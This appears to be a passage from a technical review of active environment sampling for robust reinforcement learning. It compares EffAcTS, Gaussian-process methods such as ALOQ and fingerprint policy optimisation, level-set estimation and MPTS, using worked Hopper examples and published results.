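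LearnPerf starts with arms spread evenly between 3 and 9. The first few probes land in different parts of the range. Once some heavy robots have fallen over, most later probes go to the heavy end, with an occasional one elsewhere. After the 30th probe, the fitted polynomial becomes η̂.

A fourth-degree polynomial can't follow a sudden drop. The table below gives the best least-squares fit to this invented profile, assuming no noise and equal weight on every mass:

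| Torso mass | True expected return | Fitted return |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,300 | 3,645 |
| 6.0 | 3,300 | 3,513 |
| 7.5 | 3,300 | 2,458 |
| 7.8 | 3,300 (edge of the drop) | 2,034 |
| 8.4 | 600 | 1,013 |
| 9.0 | 600 | −157 |

The fit is wrong by more than 1,000 at the edge of the drop, and it predicts a negative return at mass 9. But it predicts a lower return for every mass above 7.8 than for any mass below 7.8. SelectParams uses only the order of the predictions, so it would make no mistakes in this case.

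It draws 300 masses from the source distribution, of which about 29 will be above 7.8. It then evaluates the polynomial at each mass and keeps the 30 where its value is lowest. These are the 29 heavy robots and one just below 7.8. The policy runs once in each of the 30 environments, and TRPO updates it using those runs. The iteration uses 60 trajectories in total, compared with EPOpt's 240.

Real probes are noisy and unevenly spread, so the order will be less reliable than in this example. A narrow dip in the middle of the range would also be harder to find than a drop at one end, because the bandit might never probe inside it. *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) replaces the polynomial with a weaker assumption, that the expected returns in two environments with parameters p₁ and p₂ differ by at most L‖p₁ − p₂‖ for some constant L. It divides each parameter's range into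 bins and stores scores in a table. A table can represent a dip or a sudden drop at the resolution of its bins, but a result in one bin doesn't improve the estimate in any other. With ten bins per parameter, a joint table for four parameters would have 10,000 entries, far too many to fill with 30 probes.

### Why the probes are not training data

The 30 probes come from the current policy, so they are as up to date as the 30 training trajectories. Leaving them out of the update seems wasteful, particularly when many come from hard environments.

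CVaR weights environments inside the worst-ε subset by the source distribution, but the bandit's 30 probes may not follow that distribution. In the Hopper example, about 27% of the subset has a torso mass above 8.5, and the rest is between 7.8 and 8.5. A bandit that has found the drop may put most of its probes at or near 9.0, because the fitted return is lowest there. Its exploratory probes may be at masses where the policy already does well. An update on all 30 would therefore give too much weight to the heaviest robots and some weight to easy ones. Narayanaswami and colleagues found this pattern in their plot of the 115th iteration on the Hopper. The probes clearly didn't resemble a sample from the worst 10%, but the environments chosen in the second step mostly did.

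Keeping only the probes with low predicted returns would remove the easy environments but still leave too many very heavy ones. Reweighting could correct that in principle, but it would require estimating how likely the bandit was to choose each mass, and that probability changes after every probe. In the Atari work by Sharma and colleagues, each episode both trains the network and informs the bandit. They avoid the problem because they are not trying to sample from a particular subset of a source distribution.

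Reusing training trajectories in the bandit is easier than reusing probes for training. Each training trajectory gives a return at a known p, so it could help fit the curve in later iterations. In the published algorithm, however, only the probes update the bandit.

### Results with fewer trajectories

The main experiments varied torso mass on the Hopper and the Half-Cheetah, with all other parameters fixed at their means. Training ran for 150 iterations at ε = 0.1, and Narayanaswami and colleagues repeated the whole training procedure five times for each setting. They then tested the policies across the range of masses and compared the returns with the published EPOpt results:

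| Probes (N_B) | Training runs (N_C) | Total per iteration | Reduction from EPOpt's 240 | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 75% | Comparable to EPOpt | Comparable to EPOpt |
| 15 | 30 | 45 | 81.2% | Comparable to EPOpt | Comparable to EPOpt |
| 30 | 15 | 45 | 81.2% | Comparable to EPOpt | Comparable to EPOpt |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 87.5% | Unstable in one range of masses | Comparable to EPOpt |

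Over 150 iterations, the largest setting uses 9,000 trajectories and the smallest uses 4,500, while EPOpt uses 36,000. The only clear failure was on the Hopper at 15 + 15, where the policy was unstable in one region but kept its performance everywhere else.

These totals slightly understate the simulation required. They leave out the random environments added at the start of training to bring the batch up to 2,048 time steps, about what TRPO needs per update. An untrained Hopper falls quickly, so there could be many of these extra runs, but each is short. The totals also count trajectories rather than waiting time, which falls by less because the bandit has to run its probes one after another.

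A second set of experiments varied ground friction as well as torso mass and ran for 200 iterations. The bandit had to estimate 15 weights instead of 5. With 30 probes and 30 training runs, the policies kept full performance over almost all combinations of mass and friction on both robots, again with 75% fewer trajectories than EPOpt. Narayanaswami and colleagues also show results with 50 probes, where the reduction is 67%.

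### How accurately the bandit finds the worst 10%

Good final policies don't prove that the bandit selected the right environments, since training on any varied set of environments helps. Narayanaswami and colleagues therefore checked the selection directly on the Hopper with varying torso mass. They ran many extra trajectories at each of a large sample of masses to measure the true average returns. In each training batch, they then found the environment with the highest true return and computed its percentile in the source distribution. If the batch is exactly the worst 10%, this percentile is 10. They repeated the check every fifth iteration from the 100th to the 150th:

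| Probes (N_B) | Training runs (N_C) | Median percentile | Mean | S.d. | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 7.7 | 32.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 14.9 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 98.0 |
| 15 | 30 | 13.7 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 74.7 |
| 30 | 30 | 11.6 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 47.8 |

This test is demanding because it depends only on the easiest environment in each batch, so the medians are better than they may look. The batch is a tenth of the candidate pool. If all of it lies within the worst 14.6%, wrong choices amount to at most 4.6% of the pool, so at least 54% of the batch is from the true worst 10%, apart from sampling error. The same calculation gives at least about 51% for the second row, 63% for the third and 84% for the last. Random selection would give 10%.

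The maxima are more worrying, because a value of 98 means that a batch meant to contain the hardest environments included one of the easiest. The table doesn't show how many environments in that batch were wrong. There may have been only one, or the polynomial may have turned down at the wrong end of the range and brought in a group of easy masses. Those trajectories would do little harm in one update out of 150, but a sampler that often made such mistakes would be little better than passive sampling.

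Using more probes did not reliably help. With 15 training runs, doubling the probes from 15 to 30 left the median almost unchanged and worsened the mean and maximum. With 30 training runs, the same change improved all four figures. Since there were only eleven checkpoints per setting, these differences may well be due to chance.

The table also doesn't explain the unstable Hopper policy. That policy came from the 15 + 15 setting, which has the smallest maximum and the smallest standard deviation of the four. Too few training trajectories can't be the whole explanation, because the setting with 30 probes and 15 training runs was stable. The selection may have been poor before the first check at iteration 100, or one of the five runs may have been unlucky.

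### Reusing earlier probes

A policy usually changes only a little in one update, so probes from the previous iteration still provide some information. But they can also be misleading, because training in one environment can change the policy's performance in another after a single update. Xu and colleagues note this effect and therefore don't use raw returns as their score.

The published EffAcTS paper compromises by keeping old probes in the regression but multiplying their weight by a factor α at each iteration. A probe from k iterations ago has weight αᵏ in both sums that define ŵ. Narayanaswami and colleagues used α = 0.25, so probes from the previous iteration count a quarter as much as new ones, and probes from the iteration before that count a sixteenth as much.

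With this change, 5 probes and 15 training runs per iteration gave results comparable to EPOpt's on the Hopper with varying torso mass, using 20 trajectories instead of 240. The policy was more robust than the one trained with 15 probes and 15 training runs without history, and its returns were nearly as high. Settings with more data lost some robustness but reached higher returns, similar to those from 30 probes and 30 training runs without history.

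It is not clear how much the history contributed. At α = 0.25 the weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33, so five probes per iteration have a combined weight of about 6.7, and all the earlier iterations together add less than two probes' worth of data. It would be surprising if that alone let 5 probes do better than 15. Narayanaswami and colleagues compare the new version with their original settings, none of which had as few as five probes. There was no run at 15 + 5 without history, so the result could equally mean that five probes are enough for such a simple profile, or that the 15 + 15 runs were unlucky.

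### Weaknesses in the comparison with EPOpt

The percentages above compare EffAcTS with EPOpt results from another paper. Narayanaswami and colleagues did not rerun EPOpt, reasoning that they had used the same environments and policy network. But they replaced EPOpt's linear baseline with generalized advantage estimation, which uses a value network to reduce noise in the update. With less noise per trajectory, fewer trajectories may be enough regardless of how the environments are selected, so some of the saving could come from the estimator.

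The published EPOpt results also don't match all of the tests. Rajeswaran and colleagues report results for a policy trained with only torso mass varying for the Hopper, but not for the Half-Cheetah. Their plots over mass and friction come from policies trained with all four parameters varying, whereas the EffAcTS policies in the corresponding plots were trained with only two parameters varying. Handling fewer kinds of variation is easier, so similar-looking plots don't establish equal robustness.

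The most important missing comparison is with passive sampling that uses the same number of trajectories. This baseline would collect 60 trajectories per iteration from 60 random environments and train on all of them, with the same advantage estimator. The 10th percentile of return matters more here than the mean, because even unfiltered training gave a good mean return in the EPOpt experiments. If 60 random environments gave nearly the same 10th percentile as 30 probes and 30 selected ones, there would be little reason to use the bandit. Running EPOpt with only 60 trajectories per iteration, and keeping 6 of them, would also show whether it needed all 240.

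There is even less evidence for more than one parameter. Each plot over mass and friction comes from a single training run, and results in reinforcement learning can vary considerably between runs. The accuracy check covers only the Hopper with one parameter. There is no test on hardware.

Adding parameters also makes the regression much harder. A fourth-degree polynomial has 5 terms with one parameter, 15 with two, 35 with three and 70 with the four parameters that EPOpt varied. Thirty probes can't determine 70 weights, so much of the fitted surface would depend on the regularization. A builder with four parameters could instead use a quadratic, which has 15 terms, as many as in the two-parameter test. A quadratic can represent low returns at both ends of a range and interactions between pairs of parameters, but it blurs a sudden drop even more than the fourth-degree curve does.

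In the accuracy check, 15 to 30 probes usually locate most of the worst 10% of environments, which is still encouraging for a problem with one or two parameters and a fairly smooth profile. For larger problems, later work mostly replaces the polynomial. For example, *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats each possible training batch as an arm and chooses between batches using random draws from a learned model of difficulty, similar to Thompson sampling.

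## Modelling returns with Gaussian processes

The bandit in EffAcTS fits one polynomial to the performance profile across the whole range of environments. Its measure of uncertainty assumes that the polynomial can match the profile, so it does not reflect the error when the profile has a different shape. A Gaussian process makes the weaker assumption that similar environments give similar returns, and it provides a predicted return and an error bar for every value of the environment parameters.

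A function called the kernel defines "similar". A common choice is

k(p, p′) = s² exp(−‖p − p′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where s is the typical size of the variation in returns and ℓ, the lengthscale, is the distance over which returns stay related. Suppose some probes have given a list of returns r. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of probes, let k(p) hold those between the probes and a new environment p, and let m be the return expected before any data. With noise of variance σₙ² in each return, the prediction and its squared error bar are

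μ(p) = m + k(p)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹(r − m)

σ²(p) = k(p, p) − k(p)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(p)

The prediction is m plus a weighted sum of the deviations of the probes' returns from m, with nearby probes usually counting most. The second formula does not include the returns r, so a sampler can calculate how much a probe would shrink the error bars before running it, as long as s, ℓ and σₙ stay fixed.

For example, suppose a walking robot performs badly when its torso is very light or very heavy. Five probes at masses 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5 and 9 give returns of 1,300, 2,900, 3,300, 2,800 and 500. With m = 2,200, s = 1,500, ℓ = 1 and σₙ = 300, the error bar (one standard deviation) is about 290 at each probed mass. At mass 8.25, halfway between the last two probes, the prediction is 1,530 and the error bar doubles to 580. The result at mass 3 has almost no effect on the prediction at mass 9, whereas in a polynomial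 fit each result affects predictions over the whole range.

The builder now has to set s, ℓ and σₙ instead of the degree of a polynomial, usually by picking the values that make the observed returns most probable. With only a few probes, this can give a lengthscale that is much too long and error bars that are much too small.

### ALOQ

*Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis et al., 2016) uses a Gaussian process to choose both the policy and the environment for each simulator run. Its method, ALOQ, treats the policy's parameters θ as further inputs to the model, which predicts the return for any combination of θ and p. ALOQ alternates between two established techniques and doesn't use policy gradients. Bayesian optimization searches for the maximum of a function that is slow to evaluate by evaluating it where the model's prediction is high or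 uncertain. Bayesian quadrature estimates an average from a few well-chosen evaluations.

One iteration goes as follows.

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all runs so far.
2. For each candidate policy, average the predictions over the source distribution. This gives an estimate of the policy's average return and an error bar for that estimate.
3. Choose the policy with the highest value of estimate + κ × error bar, where κ controls how much to explore.
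4. Choose the environment in which a run of that policy would shrink the error bar on its average return the most.
5. Run that policy in that environment.
6. Take the policy with the best estimated average so far, choose an environment for it as in step 4, and run it too.

Step 4 differs from choosing the environment with the largest error bar. A very uncertain environment may be so improbable that it hardly affects the average, or so unlike the others that a run there provides no information about them. Paul and colleagues also tried choosing by error bar alone, and it performed worse.

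ALOQ maximizes the average return, not CVaR, and is designed for cases where rare events dominate that average. In one test, a robot arm has to reach a target that may be near a wall. The penalty is 100 times the remaining distance to the target, or 2,500 for a collision. The wall has 20 possible positions, and each of the ten closest to the arm has a probability of 0.75%. An arm pose that hits the wall in one of those ten positions has an expected collision penalty of 0.0075 × 2,500 = 18.75, more than twice the total expected penalty of ALOQ's typical solution. Random sampling would draw that position about once in 133 runs.

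### ALOQ compared with random environments

To test the choice of environment separately, Paul and colleagues ran a version that draws p at random from the source distribution. They also ran ALOQ without "warping", a step that stretches some parts of each input's range and compresses others. The kernel assumes that returns vary equally fast everywhere, which isn't true near a collision, and warping partly corrects for this. Apart from the friction test, the figures are medians over 20 runs:

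| Test | Chosen environments | Random environments | Chosen, without warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm near a wall (cost) | 8.9 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Arm with a breakable joint (cost) | 7.7 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Arm with uncertain friction (average cost) | 19.82 | 25.95 | – |
| Artificial function 1, with rare events (value) | 0.636 | 0.081 | 0.523 |
| Artificial function 2, with rare events (value) | 2.407 | 1.917 | 2.261 |
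| Branin function, no rare events (cost) | 330.0 | 348.0 | 327.7 |
| Hartmann function, no rare events (value) | 0.937 | 0.214 | 0.306 |

Lower costs and higher values are better. Choosing the environment roughly halved the median cost in the first two arm tests. In the second test, some angles of the first joint carry a 5% risk of a breakage with a cost of 2,000, which adds 100 to the expected cost. With random environments, the worst quarter of runs ended at a cost of 102.7 or more, so they had probably settled on a risky angle. With ALOQ, the worst quarter ended at 16.7 or more. In the friction test, 0.2% of ALOQ's episodes had a cost of 70 or more, compared with 5.5% for random environments.

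The last column shows how much the method depends on its model. In both arm tests, choosing environments without warping did slightly worse than drawing them at random with warping. The results without rare events are mixed. The difference on the Branin function is small, and the runs on the Hartmann function varied so much that the interquartile ranges overlap.

ALOQ also chose a gait from an archive of 12,514 for a six-legged robot whose legs might be damaged. When damage occurred, the chosen gait had an expected return of 77.7 in simulation, compared with 65.5 for the best gait for an undamaged robot. ALOQ clearly beat the version with random environments.

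*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Optimisation and Quadrature* (Paul, Chatzilygeroudis et al., 2020) extends the method to choose between the simulator and the real robot. The extended method uses the simulator when a simulated run would remove a large enough share of the uncertainty that a real run would remove. On a real arm that had to hit a ball, policies trained only in simulation had a median return of 4.23. In three attempts, the extended method found policies with returns of 28.18, 89.18 and 93.60, using between 13 and 48 real trials.

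### Fingerprints for neural-network policies

ALOQ needs policies with only a few parameters. A neural network has thousands, which is too many inputs for a Gaussian process. *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Paul, Osborne and Whiteson, 2018) therefore leaves the policy update to TRPO and uses the Gaussian process only to choose ψ, the settings of the distribution from which training environments are sampled, such as the probability of a rare event.

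1. Draw environments from the distribution set by ψ, run the policy in them, and update it with TRPO.
2. Run the new policy in a separate set of environments to estimate its average return over the source distribution.
3. Summarize the new policy in a "fingerprint", which is the mean and spread of either the states it visits or the actions it takes, together with the iteration number.
4. Add the result to a Gaussian process that predicts the average return after an update from ψ and the fingerprint of the policy before the update.
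5. Choose the next ψ by Bayesian optimization, with the current fingerprint held fixed.

This method predicts how useful the training data will be, whereas EffAcTS predicts how badly the current policy will do. Training on a distorted distribution biases the gradient, and the method does not correct this bias with importance weights. However, it predicts low usefulness for distributions that lead to poor updates, so it tends to avoid them.

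Paul and colleagues tested this on a walk towards a cliff edge of uncertain position and on two simulated robots. The Half-Cheetah usually has a target speed of 2, but in 2% of episodes the target is 4 and success brings a large bonus. The four-legged Ant has a 5% risk of costly damage when it exceeds a speed of 2. These are median expected returns over ten training runs:

| Training distribution | Cliff walk | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
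|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen using state fingerprints | 441.5 | 5,464.0 | 674.2 |
| Random ψ at each iteration | 358.9 | 2,132.6 | 575.6 |
| Source distribution | −135.5 | 1,071.1 | −1,669.4 |
| EPOpt | 282.1 | 4,066.0 | −1,606.6 |

On the Half-Cheetah, the method raised the probability of the rare target from 2% to about 60%. The rare event is a bonus, so a sampler that favours low returns could have missed it. Paul and colleagues therefore reversed EPOpt's filter to keep the best trajectories, but EPOpt still needed about five times as many samples as the method.

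The Ant results are weaker evidence for active selection. Most of the improvement came from making damage more frequent, and the schedule mainly affected how fast the agent learned. Choosing ψ at random eventually worked as well as active selection, as did five fixed damage probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who already knows which event matters could try a fixed, higher probability first.

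Step 2 also adds simulator runs. A few runs are enough when there are two possible environments. For continuous parameters, the method uses numerical integration, which may need far too many runs when there are several parameters.

### Probing the boundary of the worst environments

A sampler built for CVaR must identify the environments in the worst-ε subset, which cannot be determined from the average return or the single worst environment. The boundary of this subset is where the expected return equals the ε-quantile q, and the useful probes are those that determine which side of it an environment is on.

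Level-set estimation is the general problem of finding where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, use a Gaussian process to give each candidate a confidence interval. If the whole interval is above the threshold, up to a small tolerance, the algorithm labels the candidate "above", and likewise for "below". It measures next at the unlabelled candidate whose interval extends furthest on both sides of the threshold. In its simplest form, this is the earlier "straddle" rule, which chooses the highest value of

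1.96σ(p) − |μ(p) − q|

The first term favours uncertain environments, and the second favours those predicted to be near the boundary.

Suppose the source distribution in the torso-mass example above is the same truncated normal as in the EPOpt experiments. The 10th percentile of the predicted returns is about 1,880. The predicted worst 10% consists of robots lighter than about 3.6 (3.5% of the distribution) and robots heavier than about 8.1 (6.5%). The table compares the straddle rule with a bandit that looks for the lowest plausible return, μ − 1.96σ. Values are rounded to the nearest 10.

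| Torso mass | Predicted return | Error bar | Lowest plausible return | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 290 | 770 | 40 |
| 3.6 | 1,850 | 570 | 740 | **1,080** |
| 4.5 | 2,870 | 290 | 2,290 | −410 |
| 6.0 | 3,280 | 290 | 2,710 | −830 |
| 7.5 | 2,760 | 290 | 2,190 | −310 |
| 8.1 | 1,800 | 560 | 710 | 1,020 |
| 8.5 | 1,110 | 530 | 70 | 280 |
| 9.0 | 580 | 290 | **0** | −730 |

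Among these masses, the bandit would probe 9.0, which is almost certainly already in the worst 10%. The straddle rule would probe 3.6 and then probably 8.1. Those two results would help determine how much of the training batch should be light robots, but further probes at 9.0 would not.

Locating the boundary very precisely is less valuable. If the profile is smooth, environments just inside and just outside the subset have nearly the same return, so confusing them hardly changes CVaR. Missing a whole group of hard environments, such as the light robots here, is a more serious error, so a builder should keep some probes for unexplored regions.

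Gotovos and colleagues tested their algorithm on internet delays and on algae measurements from Lake Zurich. It performed about as well as the straddle rule, and both clearly beat measuring wherever the error bar was largest. They also chose measurements in batches of 30, which would let a builder run probes in parallel. Choosing the 30 highest-scoring points worked badly because they clustered together. Updating the error bars after each choice, without waiting for the result, was only slightly less accurate than choosing one point at a time.

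### When the threshold is unknown

In a real sampler, q is unknown and changes as the policy learns. The example estimated it from the model's own predictions, which can go wrong. Gotovos and colleagues tried something similar, with a threshold defined as a percentage of the function's unknown maximum. The straddle rule settled on a wrong estimate of the maximum and never corrected it. They solved this by measuring where the confidence interval was widest among points that could still affect the answer, but this took notably more measurements than with a known threshold.

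Labopin-Richard and Picheny (2016), in *Sequential design of experiments for estimating percentiles of black-box functions*, estimate the percentile directly. One of their two rules picks the point whose result is expected to change the percentile estimate the most. In a two-dimensional test, most of the chosen points were near the boundary, with a few elsewhere for exploration. After 60 evaluations in four or six dimensions, the average error was below 2% of the function's range in nearly all cases. In six dimensions, both rules beat random sampling by a wide margin for the 97th percentile, but only moderately for the 15th. Labopin-Richard and Picheny suggest that a less extreme percentile depends on a larger region, so choosing points carefully helps less. If so, active probing should help more at ε = 0.03 than at ε = 0.15. However, their functions had no noise, so a sampler for robot rollouts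 would need more runs.

*Bayesian sequential design of computer experiments for quantile set inversion* (Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem, finding the "quantile set" of designs whose probability of failure under random conditions is below a limit. For a robot, this would mean finding all controller settings that fail in at most 5% of environments, rather than the worst 5% of environments for one controller. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez, 2025) chooses the evaluations expected to change the estimated set the most. This ran two to four times faster than the 2022 method on three test functions. It could help select among a few tunable controllers, but like ALOQ it isn't suited to the thousands of weights in a neural network.

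### Data, dimensions and changing policies

The standard calculation for fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs. That time is negligible for the 30 probes in one EffAcTS iteration. If every probe from 150 iterations were kept, each fit would take about three million times as long, and most of the data would describe outdated policies.

ALOQ avoids outdated data by including θ in the model, and the fingerprint method does so by including a summary of θ. An option that takes less computation is to borrow one part of the fingerprint method's kernel and treat the iteration number as another input. With a lengthscale of two iterations, a probe from the previous iteration has a correlation of 0.88 with the current profile, and one from five iterations ago has a correlation of 0.04. Old probes then lose influence gradually, much as in the version of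 EffAcTS that reuses them. The right lengthscale depends on how fast the policy changes, which can vary a lot during training.

More environment parameters also require more probes, because each result is informative only within about a lengthscale along every parameter. Paul, Osborne and Whiteson note that Bayesian optimization has rarely succeeded with more than twenty inputs. The practical limit is probably much lower for a sampler with 30 probes per iteration, unless most of the parameters hardly affect the return.

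Sudden drops in return are hard to model with a Gaussian process, even with one parameter. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes Gaussian processes as the usual choice for level-set problems when the function is at least continuous. The Hopper profile in the EffAcTS example is discontinuous, with a drop at a torso mass of 7.8. A short lengthscale can follow the drop but leaves large error bars everywhere else, and a long one smooths the drop out. Warping helps if the drop is near one end of a parameter's range, but it treats each parameter separately, so it can't follow a boundary that depends on mass and friction together.

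## Predicting difficulty from past training rollouts

EffAcTS uses half of its runs as probes in its main setting. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed Model Predictive Task Sampling (MPTS), which learns from the training runs instead of probes. *Nature Communications* accepted the paper in 2026.

Let y be the difficulty of an environment, defined as the negative of the policy's return there. One iteration goes as follows.

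1. Train a small risk predictive model on the pairs (p, y) from the previous batch.
2. Draw a pool of candidates from the source distribution and predict the difficulty of each, with an error bar, without running the simulator.
3. Pick candidates with high scores for the training batch.
4. Run the policy in the chosen environments, update it, and keep the new pairs for the next iteration.

The first batch is random because there are no pairs to learn from yet. The runs in a batch can go in parallel, unlike the probes in EffAcTS.

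Training rollouts are less suitable than probes for predicting difficulty. They come from the policy before its latest update, and often from environments that already looked hard. Probes use the current policy and can be run in any environment where the sampler lacks information.

### The risk predictive model

Wang and colleagues use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses data into a short summary z, and its decoder network reconstructs the data from z. Here, z describes how difficulty varies across environments for one version of the policy.

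The encoder turns each pair (p, y) into a vector and averages the vectors, so the order of the pairs doesn't matter. From this average it computes the mean and variance of a normal distribution over z. The decoder takes one draw of z and any environment parameter p, and predicts the difficulty at p. Different draws of z give different difficulty curves, and μ(p) and σ(p) are the mean and standard deviation of their predictions at p.

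Training adjusts both networks to maximize

E[ Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | pᵢ, z) ] − β · KL( q(z | Hₜ) ‖ q(z | Hₜ₋₁) )

where Hₜ is the set of pairs from iteration t and q is the encoder's distribution over z. The parts have the following roles:

- log P(yᵢ | pᵢ, z) is high when the decoder gives a high probability to the difficulty that the policy actually had at pᵢ. If the decoder assumes a fixed noise level, maximizing this is the same as minimizing the squared error.
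- E averages over draws of z from q(z | Hₜ), so the decoder has to fit the data for most plausible summaries.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new summary differs from the one for the previous batch. It is zero if they are identical. A batch contains only 10 or 20 pairs in the control experiments, and this penalty stops a few unusual runs from changing the whole curve.
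- β sets the strength of the penalty.

Wang and colleagues used β = 1 for domain randomization but only 0.0001 for tasks where the policy adapts to each environment. At 0.0001 the penalty has almost no effect, so older batches influence the predictions mainly through the weights of the two networks, which carry over between iterations.

They considered a Gaussian process instead but rejected it, citing its cubic running time, its sensitivity to the kernel and its poor scaling to many environment parameters. They report no comparison, so a Gaussian process is still worth trying when there are only one or two parameters.

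### From the candidate pool to the batch

In the control experiments, a candidate's score is μ(p) + 5σ(p), where μ(p) is its predicted return and σ(p) is the uncertainty of that prediction, so uncertainty has a large weight. A candidate with a predicted return of 250 and an error bar of 60 outranks one with a predicted return of 120 and an error bar of 20.

Scores decide only part of the batch, and the rest is chosen at random. In reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fill half of each batch at random, because training only on the worst environments covers too little of the range of environments. Qu and colleagues describe the right mixture of random and score-based selection as decisive for MPTS. In the version for adaptive policies, the sampler draws 30 candidates, keeps 10 at random, and adds the 10 with the highest scores among the other 20.

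This selection is much milder than EPOpt's. If the predictions were perfect and the score ignored uncertainty, about 15 of the 20 environments would come from the harder half of the source distribution and 5 from the easier half. EPOpt at ε = 0.1 aims to take its whole batch from the hardest tenth. The randomly chosen half of the batch also gives the model data from environments that selection by score alone would undersample.

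### When rankings survive an update

Predictions from old runs are useful only if an update leaves the order of the environments mostly unchanged. Wang and colleagues give a condition for this. If K environments all have different difficulties, their order survives one gradient step with probability at least 1 − ξ when the learning rate h satisfies

h ≤ δ / ( 2G · ( M + ν·√(2·log(K(K − 1)/(2ξ))) ) )

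Here δ is the smallest difference in difficulty between any two environments. G is a limit on how fast the difficulty of any environment can change as the policy's weights change. M is the size of the gradient used for the update, and ν is the amount of noise in it.

Suppose first that there is no noise. The update moves the weights by a distance hM, so it changes each difficulty by at most about hGM. The difficulty gap between two environments can then shrink by at most 2hGM, so no pair changes order if 2hGM < δ. The logarithmic term allows for noise, which could reverse any of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

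If an update can change the expected return by at most 50 in any environment, two environments with returns of 900 and 1,100 will keep their order, but two with returns of 900 and 950 may swap. When 30 candidates have returns spread uniformly at random between 0 and 3,000, the closest two are about 3 apart on average. To guarantee that no pair swaps, an update would have to change each return by less than 2.

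Many swaps do little or no harm, however. A swap changes the batch only if it is between a selected candidate and a rejected one, and even then it matters little if the two environments are almost equally difficult. Wang and colleagues bound the expected share of the batch that changes. Their bound grows in proportion to the size of the update and to the number of rejected candidates, so a larger pool offers more choice but also more chances for mistakes near the cut-off.

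They also prove that training converges if the learning rate falls towards zero and the rankings therefore stop changing. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than the one for exact CVaR optimization, because prediction errors and the preference for uncertain environments can lead to a different final policy.

Smoothness is the assumption most likely to fail. In the earlier Hopper example, the robot falls at torso masses above 7.8. If an update raises that limit to 8.0, the expected return at mass 7.9 rises from 600 to 3,300, while at 8.1 it stays at 600. G is then very large near the limit, so the condition holds only if the policy learns almost nothing. But most of the ranking away from the limit is unaffected, so the sampler could still choose a reasonable batch.

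### Control experiments

Wang and colleagues tested MPTS on seven main control tasks, with ten training runs per method:

| Task | What varies | Range | Batch size | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVel, Walker2dVel | Target speed | 0 to 2 | 20 | 30 |
| HalfCheetahMassVel, Walker2dMassVel | Mass; target speed | 0.75 to 1.25; 0 to 2 | 20 | 30 |
| ReacherPos | Two coordinates of the goal for a robot arm | −0.2 to 0.2 each | 20 | 30 |
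| Lunar-Lander | Main engine strength | 4 to 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Ergo-Reacher | Damping and maximum torque in each of four joints | 0.1 to 2; 2 to 20 | 10 | 250 |

The Half-Cheetah, Walker and Reacher tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo and use meta-reinforcement learning (Meta-RL). In each environment, the policy first adapts by a gradient step based on trial runs, and the environment's difficulty score comes from the runs after that step. Lunar-Lander (landing a spacecraft on a pad) and Ergo-Reacher (touching a target with an arm) use ordinary domain randomization without the adaptation step.

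The main baselines are uniform sampling, which the papers call ERM, and DRM, a form of exhaustive selection that runs the policy in twice as many environments as it needs and trains on the harder half. Two other baselines are GDRM, which gives harder environments more weight in the update, and OHTM, which takes half of each batch from a memory of hard environments and the rest at random.

MPTS saves simulator runs only compared with exhaustive selection. It uses as many runs as uniform sampling, because every method trains on the same number of environments per iteration. Its benefit over uniform sampling therefore has to come from better performance in the hardest environments.

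Wang and colleagues report that MPTS had returns more than 20% better than uniform sampling in the worst 10% of environments on all five Meta-RL tasks. Some of these returns are negative, so the percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Average returns were mostly similar. During training, exhaustive selection lowered the average return on three of the tasks.

MPTS was also tested with PEARL, a different adaptation method, on two Half-Cheetah tasks from *Train Hard, Fight Easy*. When the mass varied, MPTS did over 9% better than uniform sampling in the worst 5% of environments. Its average return was about 10% higher than that of RoML, that paper's method, which runs hard tasks more often.

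On Ergo-Reacher, MPTS and exhaustive selection both improved average and tail performance. On Lunar-Lander, MPTS beat uniform sampling by more than 20% in the tail, while exhaustive selection did worse than uniform sampling. MPTS mostly selected weak engines, but it sampled all engine strengths early in training. Wang and colleagues also tested the policies on engine strengths outside the training range, from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. All methods performed poorly in the hard cases, though MPTS did best.

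### How good the predictions were

Wang and colleagues measured the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty in the selected batches. It stayed around 0.4 on Ergo-Reacher, while on Lunar-Lander it rose above 0.6 and then settled near 0.3. They attribute such declines to the policy converging, because the sampler then keeps choosing similar environments, which gives the model less varied data.

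A correlation of 0.4 is not much help in finding the small share of environments that are hardest. If predicted and actual difficulty had a joint normal distribution with this correlation, only about 27% of the environments in the predicted hardest tenth would actually be in the hardest tenth, compared with 10% by chance. About 63% of those in the predicted harder half would actually be in the harder half, compared with 50% by chance. That may be enough for a sampler that only needs to include hard environments more often than easy ones.

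The correlation is probably higher over the whole candidate pool than over the selected environments, which tend to be more alike. Noise in the returns also lowers the measured correlation. The random half of the batch is a better test and needs no extra runs. A builder can save the predictions for those environments before running them, compare them with the results, and combine several iterations to get enough data.

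### Running time compared with exhaustive selection

On Walker2dVel, exhaustive selection took 1.35 times as long as uniform sampling, and Wang and colleagues attribute the extra time to the additional simulator runs. Wen and colleagues later measured ratios of 1.34 for exhaustive selection and 1.07 for MPTS on the same task. In their domain-randomization experiments, one training run took about 3 hours with MPTS and 4.2 hours with exhaustive selection.

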